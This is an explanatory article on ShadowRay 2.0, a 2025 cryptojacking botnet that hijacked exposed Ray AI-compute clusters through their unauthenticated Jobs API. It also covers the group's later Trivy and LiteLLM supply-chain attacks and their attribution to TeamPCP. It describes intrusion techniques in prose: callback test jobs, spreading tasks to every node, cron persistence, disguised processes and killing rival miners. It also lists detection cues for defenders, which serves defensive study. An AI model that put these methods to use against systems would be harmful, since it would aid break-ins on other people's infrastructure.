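# ShadowRay 2.0: the 2025 botnet built from exposed Ray clusters

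## Ray, its job interface and the first attacks

ShadowRay 2.0 was a criminal campaign that took over clusters of computers running Ray, an open-source framework for spreading AI workloads over many machines, and used them to mine cryptocurrency. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), of the security company Oligo Security, reported it in *ShadowRay 2.0* on 18 November 2025, about two weeks after they first noticed it. They called the hijacked clusters a botnet, meaning a set of machines under an attacker's control, and traced the break-ins to a weakness in Ray that Oligo had already seen criminals use in an earlier campaign in 2023 and 2024. Most of the public account of both campaigns comes from researchers at Oligo, which sells software for detecting such attacks.

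### What Ray does

Ray began at the University of California, Berkeley. The company Anyscale maintains it, and the PyTorch Foundation, a body for open-source AI software, has hosted it since October 2025. Ray had reached 237 million downloads by then, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray* (2025). *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* (Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica, 2025) lists Netflix, Apple, JPMorgan and xAI among its users.

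Suppose a hospital group wants to train a model on ten million scans, which would take one machine four weeks. With Ray, its engineers can split the job across four machines and finish in a little over a week. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a quarter of the scans. After each small batch, it computes gradients, the numbers that show how to change each of the model's weights to reduce the error on that batch. The four machines then combine their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies stay identical. Ray's training course describes this cycle, in which one machine by convention also saves the model to disk. The engineers write the training function once. According to Ray's overview of its training library, they then specify how many workers they want and whether each needs a graphics processor (GPU), and Ray distributes the work.

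The machines form a Ray cluster. One of them, the head node, coordinates the others. According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, the head node also runs the autoscaler, a process that adds machines when jobs request more capacity than the cluster has and removes idle ones. The remaining machines, the worker nodes, only run users' code.

The head node also serves the dashboard, a web page where engineers watch jobs, read logs and look for faults. By default, the dashboard listens on port 8265, one of the numbered channels through which a machine accepts network connections. The Jobs API, a web interface for submitting code to run on the cluster, uses the same port. Ray describes a submission as a command that starts the program and a specification of the files and software packages it needs. A user can submit a job from a machine outside the cluster, such as a laptop, and then disconnect. The job continues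 until it finishes or fails.

In the hospital's case the command would start a training script, but the interface also accepts other commands, as Anyscale intended. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) describes Ray as designed to provide "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service". Security specialists normally use "remote code execution" for about the worst thing a flaw can permit. Ray provides it deliberately, because a framework that ran only approved programs would be of little use to people who write new ones every day. Ray's *Security* page warns that the software makes no distinction between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine.

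### Why network reach amounted to control

Unlike most services that can run code on request, Ray in its default configuration did not first check who sent the request. In *How to secure Ray on Google Kubernetes Engine*, Bernsen and Thomas (2024) told Google Cloud's customers that anyone who can get a request through to the head node can run code.

The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) tested the Jobs API on Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. Its testers submitted an ordinary job whose command read the machine's list of user accounts. The API ran the job without requiring a password and returned the list in the job's log. The test did not rely on a malformed request or a programming error. Anyone who repeated it could also delete other people's jobs or get access to the operating system on every node.

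Ray had an optional mode in which both sides of a connection identify themselves with certificates. Bishop Fox found that even with this mode on, an administrator could not grant permission to view the dashboard separately from permission to run jobs. The testers got the same result through a second interface, Ray Client, on another port.

The damage could also spread beyond the cluster. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, Ray's nodes had full permissions over the account's rented machines and file storage, so an intruder who obtained the nodes' credentials could alter machines that had never run Ray.

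### How a private cluster ends up public

Ray's maintainers expect users to provide the protection it lacks by running clusters on a closed network. An outsider can reach the dashboard only if it listens on an outward-facing network interface and the surrounding network lets the traffic in.

A program can listen on the loopback interface, which only programs on the same machine can reach, or on all interfaces, which opens it to every network the machine is connected to. Sources differ on Ray's default. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild*, its March 2024 report on the first campaign, says the dashboard always listens on all interfaces. The April 2024 version of Ray's *Cluster Management CLI* reference gives loopback as the default.

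Oligo's "always" is too strong, but it fits the way many teams install Ray. They run it inside containers, which are sealed packages that hold a program with everything it needs. A dashboard that listens only on a container's own loopback interface can't be reached from outside the container. Ray's dashboard guide therefore says that users of Docker, a common container system, must set the address themselves, and its example makes the dashboard listen on all interfaces. Oligo found the same setting in ready-made deployment templates on GitHub and in the official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes, the standard system for managing containers. A team that followed the instructions exactly could end up with a dashboard open to every connected network.

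That alone does not put it on the internet, because a cloud machine stays private if it has no public address or if a firewall blocks outside traffic to port 8265. Someone has to take a further step, often a small one. An engineer who wants to check a training run from home may add a firewall rule that admits all traffic to the port, although Ray's instructions recommend an encrypted tunnel. Another may publish the dashboard through a load balancer, a service that gives an internal program a public address. Alibaba Cloud's *Local access Ray Dashboard* guide warns customers against this.

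Not knowing what the dashboard does made people more likely to take such steps. When Oligo Security's researchers asked industry experts about the problem in 2024, the experts did not know the dashboard included a Jobs API. Someone who mistakes the dashboard for a monitoring page would see publishing it as a minor leak of usage charts. Ray's documentation also makes platform teams responsible for the network and developers responsible for the code, so each group can assume that the other has closed the port.

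### The 2023 report

Bishop Fox discovered the missing check on 22 August 2023, told Anyscale six days later and published its advisory on 27 November. An independent researcher, Bryce Bearchell, had reported the same behaviour during those months through huntr, a platform for bug reports. Those reports led nowhere, because Anyscale regarded the behaviour as intended. The public record, CVE-2023-48022, appeared on 28 November. (CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the catalogue that gives each known flaw a number.)

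Researchers reported five Ray flaws that autumn. Anyscale fixed four but disputed the fifth, the missing access check, arguing that access control belongs outside the cluster. Ray gained an optional token check only in version 2.52.0. Bishop Fox at first swapped the flaw's CVE number with that of another Ray flaw, which let outsiders relay web requests through the dashboard, and corrected the mistake a week later. The US government's record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), still listed the missing check under the other flaw's category after it was revised in December 2025.

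OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the entry in Google's database of open-source flaws, gives a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker can work over a network, without special conditions, an account or tricking a user into clicking something, and the possible harm to secrecy, integrity and availability is high. Every input to the fixed scoring formula takes its worst value except scope, which covers harm to systems under a separate security authority and keeps the score below 10. The formula assumes that the attacker can reach the service. Anyscale and its critics disagreed about how often a stranger could do so in practice, which the score does not measure.

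### The first campaign, September 2023 to March 2024

In March 2024, Oligo disclosed that intruders had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for about seven months. It named the campaign ShadowRay and called it the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure. The R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* dates the disclosure to 26 March.

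Much of the evidence came from the exposed dashboards that had let the intruders in. Ray's dashboard lists past jobs, so Oligo's researchers could see what the intruders had run. The oldest hostile job they found dated from 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before the CVE record appeared, so whoever sent it did not need the published advisory.

Some jobs only made the cluster look up a domain name that the attackers controlled. From the lookup, the attackers learned that their code had run and on which machine. They used Interactsh, a free tool that legitimate testers also use, and disguised the code with a simple text encoding. A defender could have noticed a training machine looking up random-looking names that no training job needs.

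Other jobs delivered a payload, the code that an attacker makes a victim's machine fetch and run. Several opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine out to the attacker, who can then type commands on it. Attackers use an outgoing connection because many firewalls inspect incoming connections closely but let outgoing ones through. When Oligo submitted one such payload to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products, none of the 59 products flagged it.

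Most of the hijacked clusters that Oligo identified held reverse shells or mining software. Mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission is called cryptojacking, and Ray clusters suit it because so many of them contain GPUs. Some of the miners ran only in memory and left no file on disk for a scanner to find. But they had to stay in contact with a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work and shares out the proceeds, so defenders could also look for that steady outgoing traffic. Oligo found one attacker's account ranked 148th out of 3,216 on a pool's public leaderboard.

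The victims, which Oligo did not name, worked in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma, medicine and video analytics. Oligo's account of their losses combines what the intruders took with what they could have taken. Job histories show that the intruders successfully ran a command that copies a machine's hashed passwords more than once. The compromised machines also held database passwords, private keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. An intruder could have used these to download customer databases, replace a company's published models or drain its accounts. Oligo showed that intruders could reach these credentials, but not that anyone used them.

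The size of the campaign is less certain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and, elsewhere in the same report, hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many nodes. Two days after the disclosure, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 315 hosts worldwide with exposed dashboards (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). A cluster normally has one dashboard, on its head node, so 315 hosts could represent thousands of machines, and some owners may have closed their ports by then. Hundreds of clusters is therefore the safer estimate.

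Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost one billion dollars. It noted that the most expensive GPU machines on Amazon's cloud cost $858,480 a year. At that price, a billion dollars rents about 1,165 machines for a year. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) later described the sum as what users had to pay for hijacked machines and computing time, but Oligo had not measured any such loss.

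Colter and colleagues wrote for MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps two widely used catalogues of attacks. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) lists the campaign as C0045 and sorts the intruders' actions into standard techniques. MITRE ATLAS, the sister catalogue for AI systems, lists it as case AML.CS0023. PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay* reproduces the ATLAS entry, which traces the attack from scanning for dashboards to theft and mining, mostly describing what adversaries "could" do. Both MITRE entries draw their facts from Oligo, so they help defenders compare the campaign with others but don't independently confirm it.

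In *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022 new verification tooling available*, Anyscale acknowledged Oligo's evidence that attackers had exploited misconfigured clusters. It said the clusters it hosted were unaffected because they had authentication switched on. It also released a tool for owners to test whether their ports were open, but warned that a clean result was no guarantee.

ATT&CK dates the last sighting of the campaign to March 2024, the month of Oligo's report. The break-ins may have continued after the published observations stopped. Lumelsky and Elbaz found signs that the operation they exposed in 2025 could have been running since September 2024, only six months after that last sighting.

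## How the attack worked: evidence from hijacked clusters

Lumelsky and Elbaz returned to Ray in 2025 after noticing that some of Oligo's customers ran it. Oligo says the campaign neither targeted nor hit those customers, who already used its monitoring product, so the evidence comes from clusters outside its customer base. Oligo advertises the product in the same report and therefore has a commercial interest in the campaign looking serious.

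### What Oligo could see

As in 2024, Oligo relied on the job histories on open dashboards. Ray also shows the output of jobs sent through the Jobs API, so the researchers could read the error messages from the intruders' failed attempts as well as their code. They could also see the command lines and environment variables of running programs. (Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords.)

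Some of the intruders were still connected, and Oligo watched one reverse shell that had been open for 22 hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026), in *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, describe two more that began on 21 and 26 September 2025 and lasted until 2 November, the longer one for six weeks. GitLab and Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, took part in that later investigation.

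Ray's job history gave researchers an incomplete record of the attacks, because commands typed into a reverse shell are not Ray jobs and leave no entry there. Some intruders also changed a victim's firewall to keep rivals out, which could have shut out researchers too. Oligo did not say how many clusters were hijacked. It had confirmed only a portion of the more than 200,000 exposed servers as vulnerable or compromised, and CyberScoop's *Hackers turn open-source AI framework into global cryptojacking operation* repeated that caveat.

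### From a test job to every node

Oligo pieced the attack together from several clusters. On the hospital group's four machines, whose dashboard was open to the internet, the attack would have begun with a test job like those the earlier intruders had used. The job's only command made the machine contact an Interactsh address, so the attackers could see that the cluster was open. They sent such jobs to large numbers of addresses. The hospital's job history would show a very short job that nobody on the team had submitted.

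Some of the jobs that followed looked up the operating system and the account they were running under. Others checked whether the machine was rented from Amazon or had at least four processors (CPUs), a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. Their code labelled a machine with eight CPUs and full administrator rights a "VERY GOOD BOY". Oligo recognised the entry code from public demonstrations of the Ray flaw. When a job failed, the attackers could read the error message on the same dashboard and send a corrected version. The job histories contain such corrections.

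A longer Python job then counted the cluster's CPUs and GPUs and submitted a takeover job requesting 60% of them. Oligo suspected from the comments that an AI model had written the code.

The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to reach the other machines in a cluster. Ray lets a user pin a task to a particular node. The attackers' job listed every live node and pinned one task to each, and each task downloaded and ran the same script, at first from GitLab and later from GitHub. The Hacker News (2025) pointed out that this method also reached nodes that do not face the internet. Worker nodes accept tasks from their own cluster, so the attackers didn't need a second break-in or a stolen password. A defender could have noticed a job starting an identical task on every node, and all the nodes then downloading the same file from a public code-hosting site.

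### Persistence and concealment

The script added an entry to cron, the standard Linux scheduler, that downloaded and ran the attackers' latest code every 15 minutes. If an engineer killed the miner at 10:05, it could be running again at 10:15. Closing port 8265 by then would not have stopped the downloads, because the infected machine itself initiated them.

The attackers also installed services that start with the machine and added commands to a file that runs whenever a user opens a terminal. They tried several accounts until they could add their own login key to the administrator's account, which let them return without using Ray. Underhill (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*, advises owners to watch for unexpected changes to scheduled tasks, services and login keys, and to rebuild machines regularly from a clean image.

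The attackers gave their malicious programs names that looked routine. One ran under the name of a kernel worker, a background task that every Linux machine runs in large numbers. The attackers disguised one miner as a DNS filter and another as a copy of Python 3.6. A genuine kernel worker has no program file on disk, so an administrator can identify a fake by checking whether the process has one. The miners' traffic was harder to pick out because it was encrypted and used port 443, like ordinary traffic to secure websites.

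In the second phase, after the move to GitHub, the attackers added a custom loader that unpacked compressed code and called the operating system's kernel directly. Programs normally make such calls through a standard library that many security products monitor, but the loader bypassed it. On VirusTotal, 28 of 65 products flagged the miner from this phase.

Other criminals had found the same clusters. The attackers' scripts killed processes named after well-known miners, as well as any process using more than 25% of a CPU. They identified the attackers' own miner by its mining pool and left it running. They also blocked the addresses of rival pools. Training runs use a lot of CPU too, so the same rule could kill them, and Oligo found that the competing groups often terminated legitimate work. The hospital's first visible sign of the attack might have been a training job that kept dying without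 explanation.

This competition also makes the evidence harder to attribute. Oligo found several reverse shells on different ports and could not tell whether they belonged to competing attackers or were one group's backups. Some of what it found on a cluster may therefore have been left by someone other than IronErn440, the account name it used to track the operators.

### Spread from cluster to cluster

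Oligo called the botnet self-propagating because its victims helped to find new ones. In its account, a hijacked cluster scans for open Ray dashboards and sends them the test job. When a dashboard runs the job, the attacker sees the callback and sends the full payload. The new victim then joins the botnet and starts scanning too. An owner could spot this stage by noticing a training cluster submitting jobs to many outside addresses.

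ShadowRay 2.0 only partly fits the usual definition of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone directing each copy. Lumelsky and Elbaz, The Hacker News and the cloud security company Wiz all used the word, but the callback and the full payload both passed through the attacker. A program on the attacker's server may have handled both steps, and Oligo believed the campaign was automated, partly because the group opened a new GitHub account within two hours of losing one. Even so, the cycle depended on that server in a way a true worm would not. If defenders cut it off, hijacked clusters could go on scanning without infecting anyone.

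Morag (2026), in *Threat Alert*, describes a later tool that comes closer to a worm. It belonged to TeamPCP, the criminal group to which Oligo attributed ShadowRay 2.0 in August 2026. The tool scans large lists of internet addresses for Ray dashboards and open Docker interfaces, checks that they accept commands and submits the hostile job itself. It does not call back to the attacker between finding a victim and infecting it, although it still downloads its address lists from a GitHub account. The group also installed scanners on infected machines as permanent services.

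Oligo also wrote that scanning from victims' machines produced exponential growth. It published no count of new infections over time, so the growth rate is unknown.

### Mining, and two misleading percentages

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-documented use of the hijacked machines. Oligo found XMRig, an open-source Monero miner, on clusters running at 99% of their CPU capacity. The mining pool's records showed regular payouts. In the second phase, the attackers checked machines for NVIDIA GPUs and added Rigel, a miner built for those GPUs.

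The way Ray counts CPUs explains the apparent conflict between the 99% figure and Oligo's statement that the attackers limited CPU use to about 60% to avoid notice. According to Ray's *Resources*, a job's CPU request helps the scheduler decide what to run where, but does not limit what the job then uses. If the takeover job requests 60 CPUs on a machine with 100, Ray records 60 as taken and offers the other 40 to other jobs, but it does not stop the miner from running on all 100.

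On one cluster of more than a thousand nodes, Oligo saw 60% of the machines running at 100% CPU. Underhill, however, reported that the miners typically used about 60% of the available CPU and GPU resources, and Wiz described a cap on usage. An administrator who relied on those accounts might not suspect a machine running at 100%. Ray's dashboard can show both requested and physical use, and the physical figure is the one to check.

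The GPU evidence is less clear. On one cluster, 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU utilisation, and Oligo concluded that a hidden miner was running. However, NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines GPU utilisation as the share of a sampling period, at most one second, during which the GPU was executing a program, so memory can stay full while the GPU does nothing.

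These readings could therefore have come from a miner that had stalled or was waiting to start, or from a legitimate model that was loaded and waiting for its next request. A working miner should raise utilisation, unless something interfered with the measurement. Oligo said Ray's figure stayed low because XMRig ran as a subprocess when it took over the GPU. But according to Ray's own description, its dashboard shows physical GPU use for each machine, which should include programs that Ray did not schedule.

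Faulty reporting can also produce a 0% GPU reading. In a 2025 post on Ray's forum, *Dashboard fails to show utilization for nodes with MIG slice*, a user describes nodes with partitioned GPUs whose readings all appeared as 0% or "N/A" after an error in Ray's statistics program. That error also removed the memory reading, so it does not match what Oligo saw. Malware could also have falsified the reading. *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes malware that altered the NVIDIA software that reports GPU use. Oligo saw significant GPU use on other clusters and found the Rigel miner, so the case for GPU mining does not depend on the cluster that showed 0%.

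### Data theft and denial of service

In the one clear theft Oligo reported, the attackers searched job settings and configuration files and copied out the credentials for a MySQL database. These gave full administrator access to the database, which was behind a live application. It is unknown whether anyone used them to read or change the data. The attackers also searched for Amazon cloud credentials, and Oligo found many other cloud credentials and security tokens that they could access.

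The attackers may have stolen AI models, but this is unconfirmed. Some hijacked machines held companies' own trained models, and Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that attackers "could steal them", along with source code and user data. One server was connected to a network drive with a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. The attackers could access the archive, but Oligo did not report that they copied it. Wiz's summary nevertheless lists source code, models and datasets as stolen.

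Oligo also wrote that the archive would expand to petabytes. That is hard to believe, since even one petabyte would require compression of more than 4,000 to one, and trained models compress poorly.

Oligo observed the attackers using hijacked machines for denial of service, overloading targets so that real users can't get through. They ran sockstress, a tool that opens connections to a server and holds them open until the server can run out of memory for new visitors. Oligo described the targets as production websites but also noted that the attacks went to port 3333, which mining pools commonly use. Rival pools are the likelier target, because public websites normally use other ports and the attackers' own firewall rules blocked port 3333 to hinder competing miners. Oligo did not establish whether the attacks knocked anything offline, and its suggestion that the group could rent out this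 capacity is speculation.

### What the computing time was worth

The attackers particularly sought NVIDIA's A100 GPUs, which Lumelsky and Elbaz priced at $3 to $4 an hour on cloud platforms. At those rates, running one A100 for a year costs about $26,000 to $35,000.

Their example of a very large victim is the cluster with more than a thousand nodes, which they valued at more than $3 million a year in one place and $4 million in another. For a thousand nodes, that is $3,000 to $4,000 each per year, or roughly 34 to 46 cents an hour. A thousand A100s would cost $26 million to $35 million a year, so most of these nodes must have been much cheaper machines.

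The $3 million to $4 million is the price of renting the whole cluster for a year, which is more than the intrusion cost its owner. At those prices, with 60% of the cluster busy mining, the diverted computing time was worth about $35,000 to $46,000 a week. The owner was presumably already paying for most of the machines and lost the work they would otherwise have done. On a cluster with an autoscaler, the attackers' requests for capacity could also raise the bill by causing Ray to add rented machines.

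The attackers' income is not known, and none of these sums measures it. A mining pool pays cryptocurrency for completed calculations, regardless of what the machine costs to rent. Mining on cloud machines at full price normally loses money, but here the victims paid the rent. In the second phase, the attackers ranked first among more than 100 miners on a small, new pool, and their output kept rising until Oligo reported the account to GitHub.

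In the abstract for a conference talk, Elbaz and Lumelsky (2026) reported finding "billions worth of compute" that attackers had compromised. At $4 million a year per cluster, $1 billion would take 250 clusters as valuable as their thousand-node example. The "billions" figure is also the value of the machines, not the attackers' earnings. The closest evidence on earnings comes from TeamPCP's later campaign, in which Morag found 15 machines mining for the group and judged that they did not bring in much.

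## How the malware was delivered and who ran it: repositories and account records

In the first phase of ShadowRay 2.0, infected machines fetched instructions from a public project on GitLab, a site where programmers store and share code. The project belonged to the account ironern440, after which Oligo named the operators. The project held separate scripts for preparing a machine, launching the miner and keeping it running.

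### Why the attackers used GitLab and GitHub

Defenders can block a rented server that delivers malware with little disruption. Blocking GitLab or GitHub is harder because engineers use the same sites for legitimate code. If the hospital group had blocked its cluster's access to GitHub, it would have stopped its own downloads as well as the intruders'. The traffic is also encrypted, so a firewall that does not decrypt it can see that a machine contacted GitHub but not which project it downloaded from. Hosting is free, and opening a new account takes minutes.

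Version control, which records every change to a project, let the attackers update the whole botnet from one place. Each edit could reach the infected machines at their next 15-minute check. Lumelsky and Elbaz looked at the files on 2 and 4 November 2025. Between those dates, the attackers changed the pattern their script used to recognise its own miner. In a comment in one later version, they announced a new mining pool and wallet. Without the new pattern, the script could have mistaken the attackers' own miner for a rival's and killed it.

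Public hosting also had disadvantages for the attackers, because Oligo's researchers could read each edit as it appeared and GitLab kept records of who logged in and from where.

The attackers kept some programs on their own file servers instead of GitLab, including the loader from the second phase and a program that opened reverse shells. They often took the miners from GitHub's release pages, where projects publish finished programs. Some of the repositories Oligo inspected held only miners to download and no source code. At least one seemed to be more than six years old, so the attackers may have found it instead of creating it. Oligo suggests searching for repositories with many releases and no code, although companies that keep their source code private publish legitimate software in the same way. The attackers also downloaded XMRig and Rigel from the developers' own pages, which a takedown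 of the attackers' accounts would not affect.

The malware used a public service to look up which country a machine was in. If the machine was in China, the malware fetched a separate script that downloaded files through a relay site instead of directly from GitHub. Oligo thought the relay might get around Chinese censorship of domain lookups, or company rules that block GitHub. The extra script shows that the attackers wanted Chinese clusters, but it doesn't indicate where they lived. It also made the attack easier to spot, since a training machine has little reason to look up its own country and then contact a GitHub relay.

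### Takedowns and recovery

GitLab had blocked at least one related account before Oligo made its report: least3654, whose name remained in a disabled line of one of the scripts. GitLab removed the ironern440 account and project on 5 November 2025, after Oligo reported them. By 10 November the attackers had a new repository on GitHub, which Oligo found through a hijacked cluster's payload. GitHub blocked the account hosting it on 17 November, and the attackers opened another within two hours. The campaign was still active when Oligo published its findings on 18 November.

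The GitLab removal broke the update system for machines that knew only the old address. It did not stop miners already running or close the dashboards. The attackers could submit a new job to any cluster that was still open and point the job to GitHub. They could also return through the login keys they had planted. Oligo published no count from before and after the removal, so the number of machines they lost is unknown. To shut the attackers out permanently, each owner had to close the port and clean the machines, which neither GitLab nor GitHub could do.

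The two-hour recovery, which Oligo took as a sign that the campaign was automated, is weak evidence because a person with a copy of the scripts could open an account and upload them well within that time. The first recovery took up to five days, which is slow for an automatic system. The attackers may have prepared a spare account after losing the first one. Replacements that appeared within seconds, or at the same interval after every removal, would be better evidence of automation. The scanning and infection could still have been automated even if someone replaced the accounts by hand.

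### Did a language model write the code?

Oligo described the campaign as attackers using AI to attack AI. Lumelsky and Elbaz based the claim that the attackers used AI on the style of the code. One script contained docstrings, which are notes explaining what code does, and printed messages that served no purpose. One of its comments read "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well", as if someone had asked for that. The later GitHub version had a long changelog and notes in capital letters. One note put the words "China Version" between double asterisks, which chatbots commonly use to mark bold text.

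The asterisks and the "as well" comment are the strongest evidence because they look like leftovers from a chat. The other features are weaker because many programmers write docstrings and changelogs. The attackers also copied code from public demonstrations of the Ray flaw, so other people could have written some of the explanations. Oligo did not compare the scripts with malware known to be written by humans, which would have shown how unusual these features are. The attackers later deleted all the comments from one script. Oligo suspected a model had done that too, but an ordinary text editor can also do it.

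Oligo describes the code as "likely" AI-generated in its detailed analysis, but writes in its introduction that the analysis "shows" attackers used AI-generated payloads. "Likely" is the better reading. Prompts saved on a suspect's computer, or an AI company's records of a conversation that produced the scripts, would be much stronger evidence.

Even then, the model might have contributed little beyond speed, because public demonstrations had already narrowed the gap between reading about an attack on Ray and running it at scale. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that language models have greatly narrowed that gap for attacks in general, but he was discussing TeamPCP and similar groups, not these scripts.

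### The evidence for TeamPCP

In November 2025 Oligo described the operators as entirely new, meaning unconnected with the 2024 campaign. Nine months later, Lumelsky and Elbaz attributed ShadowRay 2.0 to TeamPCP, which became publicly known under that name in late 2025. They also connected TeamPCP with TA-NATALSTATUS, a name for attackers who had been hijacking servers running the Redis database.

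The attribution holds only if the people behind the ironern440 account broke into the Ray clusters and also belonged to TeamPCP. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second.

The strongest link between the GitLab accounts and the attacks is a single IP address. From 15 October to 2 November 2025, it received reverse shells from a hijacked Ray cluster. Between 2 and 4 November, someone logged in to GitLab as ironern440 from the same address, and on 16 November it received reverse shells from a second victim. GitLab supplied the login data, so the link does not depend only on what Oligo saw on the clusters. Oligo says least3654 also logged in from this address, but gives no dates for those logins.

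Oligo describes the two uses of the address as simultaneous, although its dates show one following the other. The address belonged to a hosting company in Indonesia, and hosting companies reassign addresses when customers leave. But it is unlikely that the address passed for two days to a different customer who happened to own the account that hosted the malware, then returned to the intruders. A more realistic alternative is that several criminals shared one server. Either way, whoever controlled ironern440 was closely connected to the break-ins, but none of this evidence yet involves TeamPCP.

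The best evidence linking the campaign to TeamPCP is a domain named after masscan, an internet-scanning tool. On 26 July 2025, a hijacked Ray cluster logged a command to download and run a script from that domain. Oligo found that TeamPCP's GitHub account later listed the domain as the group's official website. In *TeamPCP (UNC6780)* (2026), the cyber-intelligence company KELA reports recovering an archived GitHub profile, belonging to a persona linked to TeamPCP, that gave the same domain as a contact point. The domain had also once hosted a link to the group's Telegram channel.

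KELA also found a script, credited to the same persona, that searches cloud providers' addresses for exposed Ray clusters and Docker interfaces. There is therefore good evidence that TeamPCP was interested in Ray and that someone used its domain to attack a Ray cluster in July 2025. But KELA does not mention ShadowRay. Rival criminals were fighting over the same clusters, so the July intruder and the owner of ironern440 could have been different people.

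A file server that Oligo attributes to TeamPCP might link the group to the attacks on Ray clusters. Clusters downloaded malware from the server on several days in September and on 2 October 2025, and the two reverse shells that stayed open for weeks connected to it. In February 2026, TeamPCP's domain pointed to the server's address. This suggests that TeamPCP controlled the server, but a domain's owner can point it at any address, including that of someone else's machine, and Oligo had published this address three months earlier.

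Both long-lived shells ended on 2 November, the same day that every reverse shell on the first victim of the Indonesian server stopped at once. If they all ran on the same cluster, one operator may have shut them down together, or the cluster's owner may have restarted it. Oligo does not say whether it was the same cluster. Oligo reports that the GitLab and GitHub accounts shared infrastructure with TeamPCP, but gives no login record that places those accounts on TeamPCP's domain or file server. The FBI has published a list of addresses it suspects TeamPCP of using, and comparing that list with Oligo's servers would provide an independent check.

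The reused scripts and file paths are well documented, but they are the weakest evidence of who was involved. The July 2025 command used a directory with a random-looking six-character name and a script called ndt.sh. CloudSEK's *The Ghost in the Machine* describes the same directory and script name in attacks on Redis. The directory name would not recur by chance, but anyone who captured the malware could have copied it, and criminals who take over each other's victims have many chances to do so.

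CloudSEK describes TA-NATALSTATUS using methods that resemble those of ShadowRay 2.0. The group looked for Redis servers that accepted commands without a password, used the database's normal functions to schedule a download, killed rival miners and then blocked the port it had used to get in. Many cryptojacking groups do much the same. Oligo says TeamPCP's domain served as a backup for TA-NATALSTATUS. That would be firmer evidence of a link than the shared scripts, but the domain is not on CloudSEK's list of the group's malicious domains.

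Oligo's claim that the activity goes back to 2020 is even weaker. CloudSEK traced the Redis attacks to a worm that the security company Trend Micro reported that year, because the worm's methods looked like an earlier version of those used in the attacks. This is evidence that the malware belongs to one family, but its authors may have changed over five years.

Oligo says it cannot tell whether TeamPCP is an older group under a new name, shares operators with that group or only worked closely with it. TeamPCP claims that it "rebranded" in late 2025. Austin Larsen of Google's threat-intelligence group described TeamPCP to KrebsOnSecurity as "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" with one clear centre, so the question may not have a simple answer. Members of such a community could share servers and scripts without all taking part in each campaign.

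No other organisation has confirmed the attribution in detail. Oligo thanks GitLab and Mandiant for independently reviewing the work, but only Oligo's report describes their contributions. Mascellino's news article, *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation*, summarises the same findings. MITRE ATT&CK's *TeamPCP* (2026) lists five other names for the group, and neither IronErn440 nor TA-NATALSTATUS is among them, but MITRE last changed that entry on 31 July 2026, five days before Oligo published its case. TeamPCP was probably involved in attacks on Ray, but it is less certain that the group was responsible for all of ShadowRay 2.0.

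### When the campaign began

Oligo said in its first report that the operation could have been active since September 2024, but gave no dated evidence from that month. The earliest dated event in either of its reports on ShadowRay 2.0 is the command of 26 July 2025, about ten months later. Public certificate records show that TeamPCP's domain was in use by 11 May 2025, but not that anyone was using it against Ray.

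The July 2025 date assumes that TeamPCP ran the campaign. Without that assumption, the earliest dated activity at the address tied to ironern440 is the set of reverse shells that began on 15 October. The campaign may well have started before anyone recorded it, because intruders had been attacking Ray since 2023. Oligo estimates that it began in September 2024, but July 2025 is the earliest start that a dated record supports so far.

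### Supply-chain attacks and the arrests

TeamPCP's first large operation under its own name peaked around Christmas 2025 and targeted Docker interfaces and websites vulnerable to a flaw known as React2Shell. In March 2026 the group turned to software supply-chain attacks, which reach a product through the tools its makers use. It planted malicious code in Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws, and in LiteLLM, which connects applications to more than 100 language models. When developers installed the altered versions, the code stole their passwords and access keys, which the group could then use to tamper with the next tool.

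These attacks did far more documented damage than ShadowRay 2.0. By early April, Mandiant had counted more than 1,000 affected online business-software environments, and the EU's cybersecurity service had confirmed a breach of the European Commission's cloud, according to Hartman's (2026) diary of the attacks for the SANS Internet Storm Center. Australian police later estimated that the malicious code might have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and let attackers steal over half a million credentials.

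On 26 August 2026, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The Australian Federal Police had worked with the state police and the FBI. An FBI representative called the 21-year-old the group's alleged leader. Vicens reported for Reuters that the two men face 14 charges between them. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* lists eight charges against the 21-year-old, including supplying data for computer crimes and dealing with at least $100,000 in criminal proceeds.

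In an interview with KrebsOnSecurity that July, he had given a much lower figure of about $20,000 for his total earnings from his work with TeamPCP. He also said he had stopped committing crimes for the group in March, just before the LiteLLM attack. KELA found that the administrator of TeamPCP's Telegram channel announced a handover late that month, but it could not tell whether he had really left.

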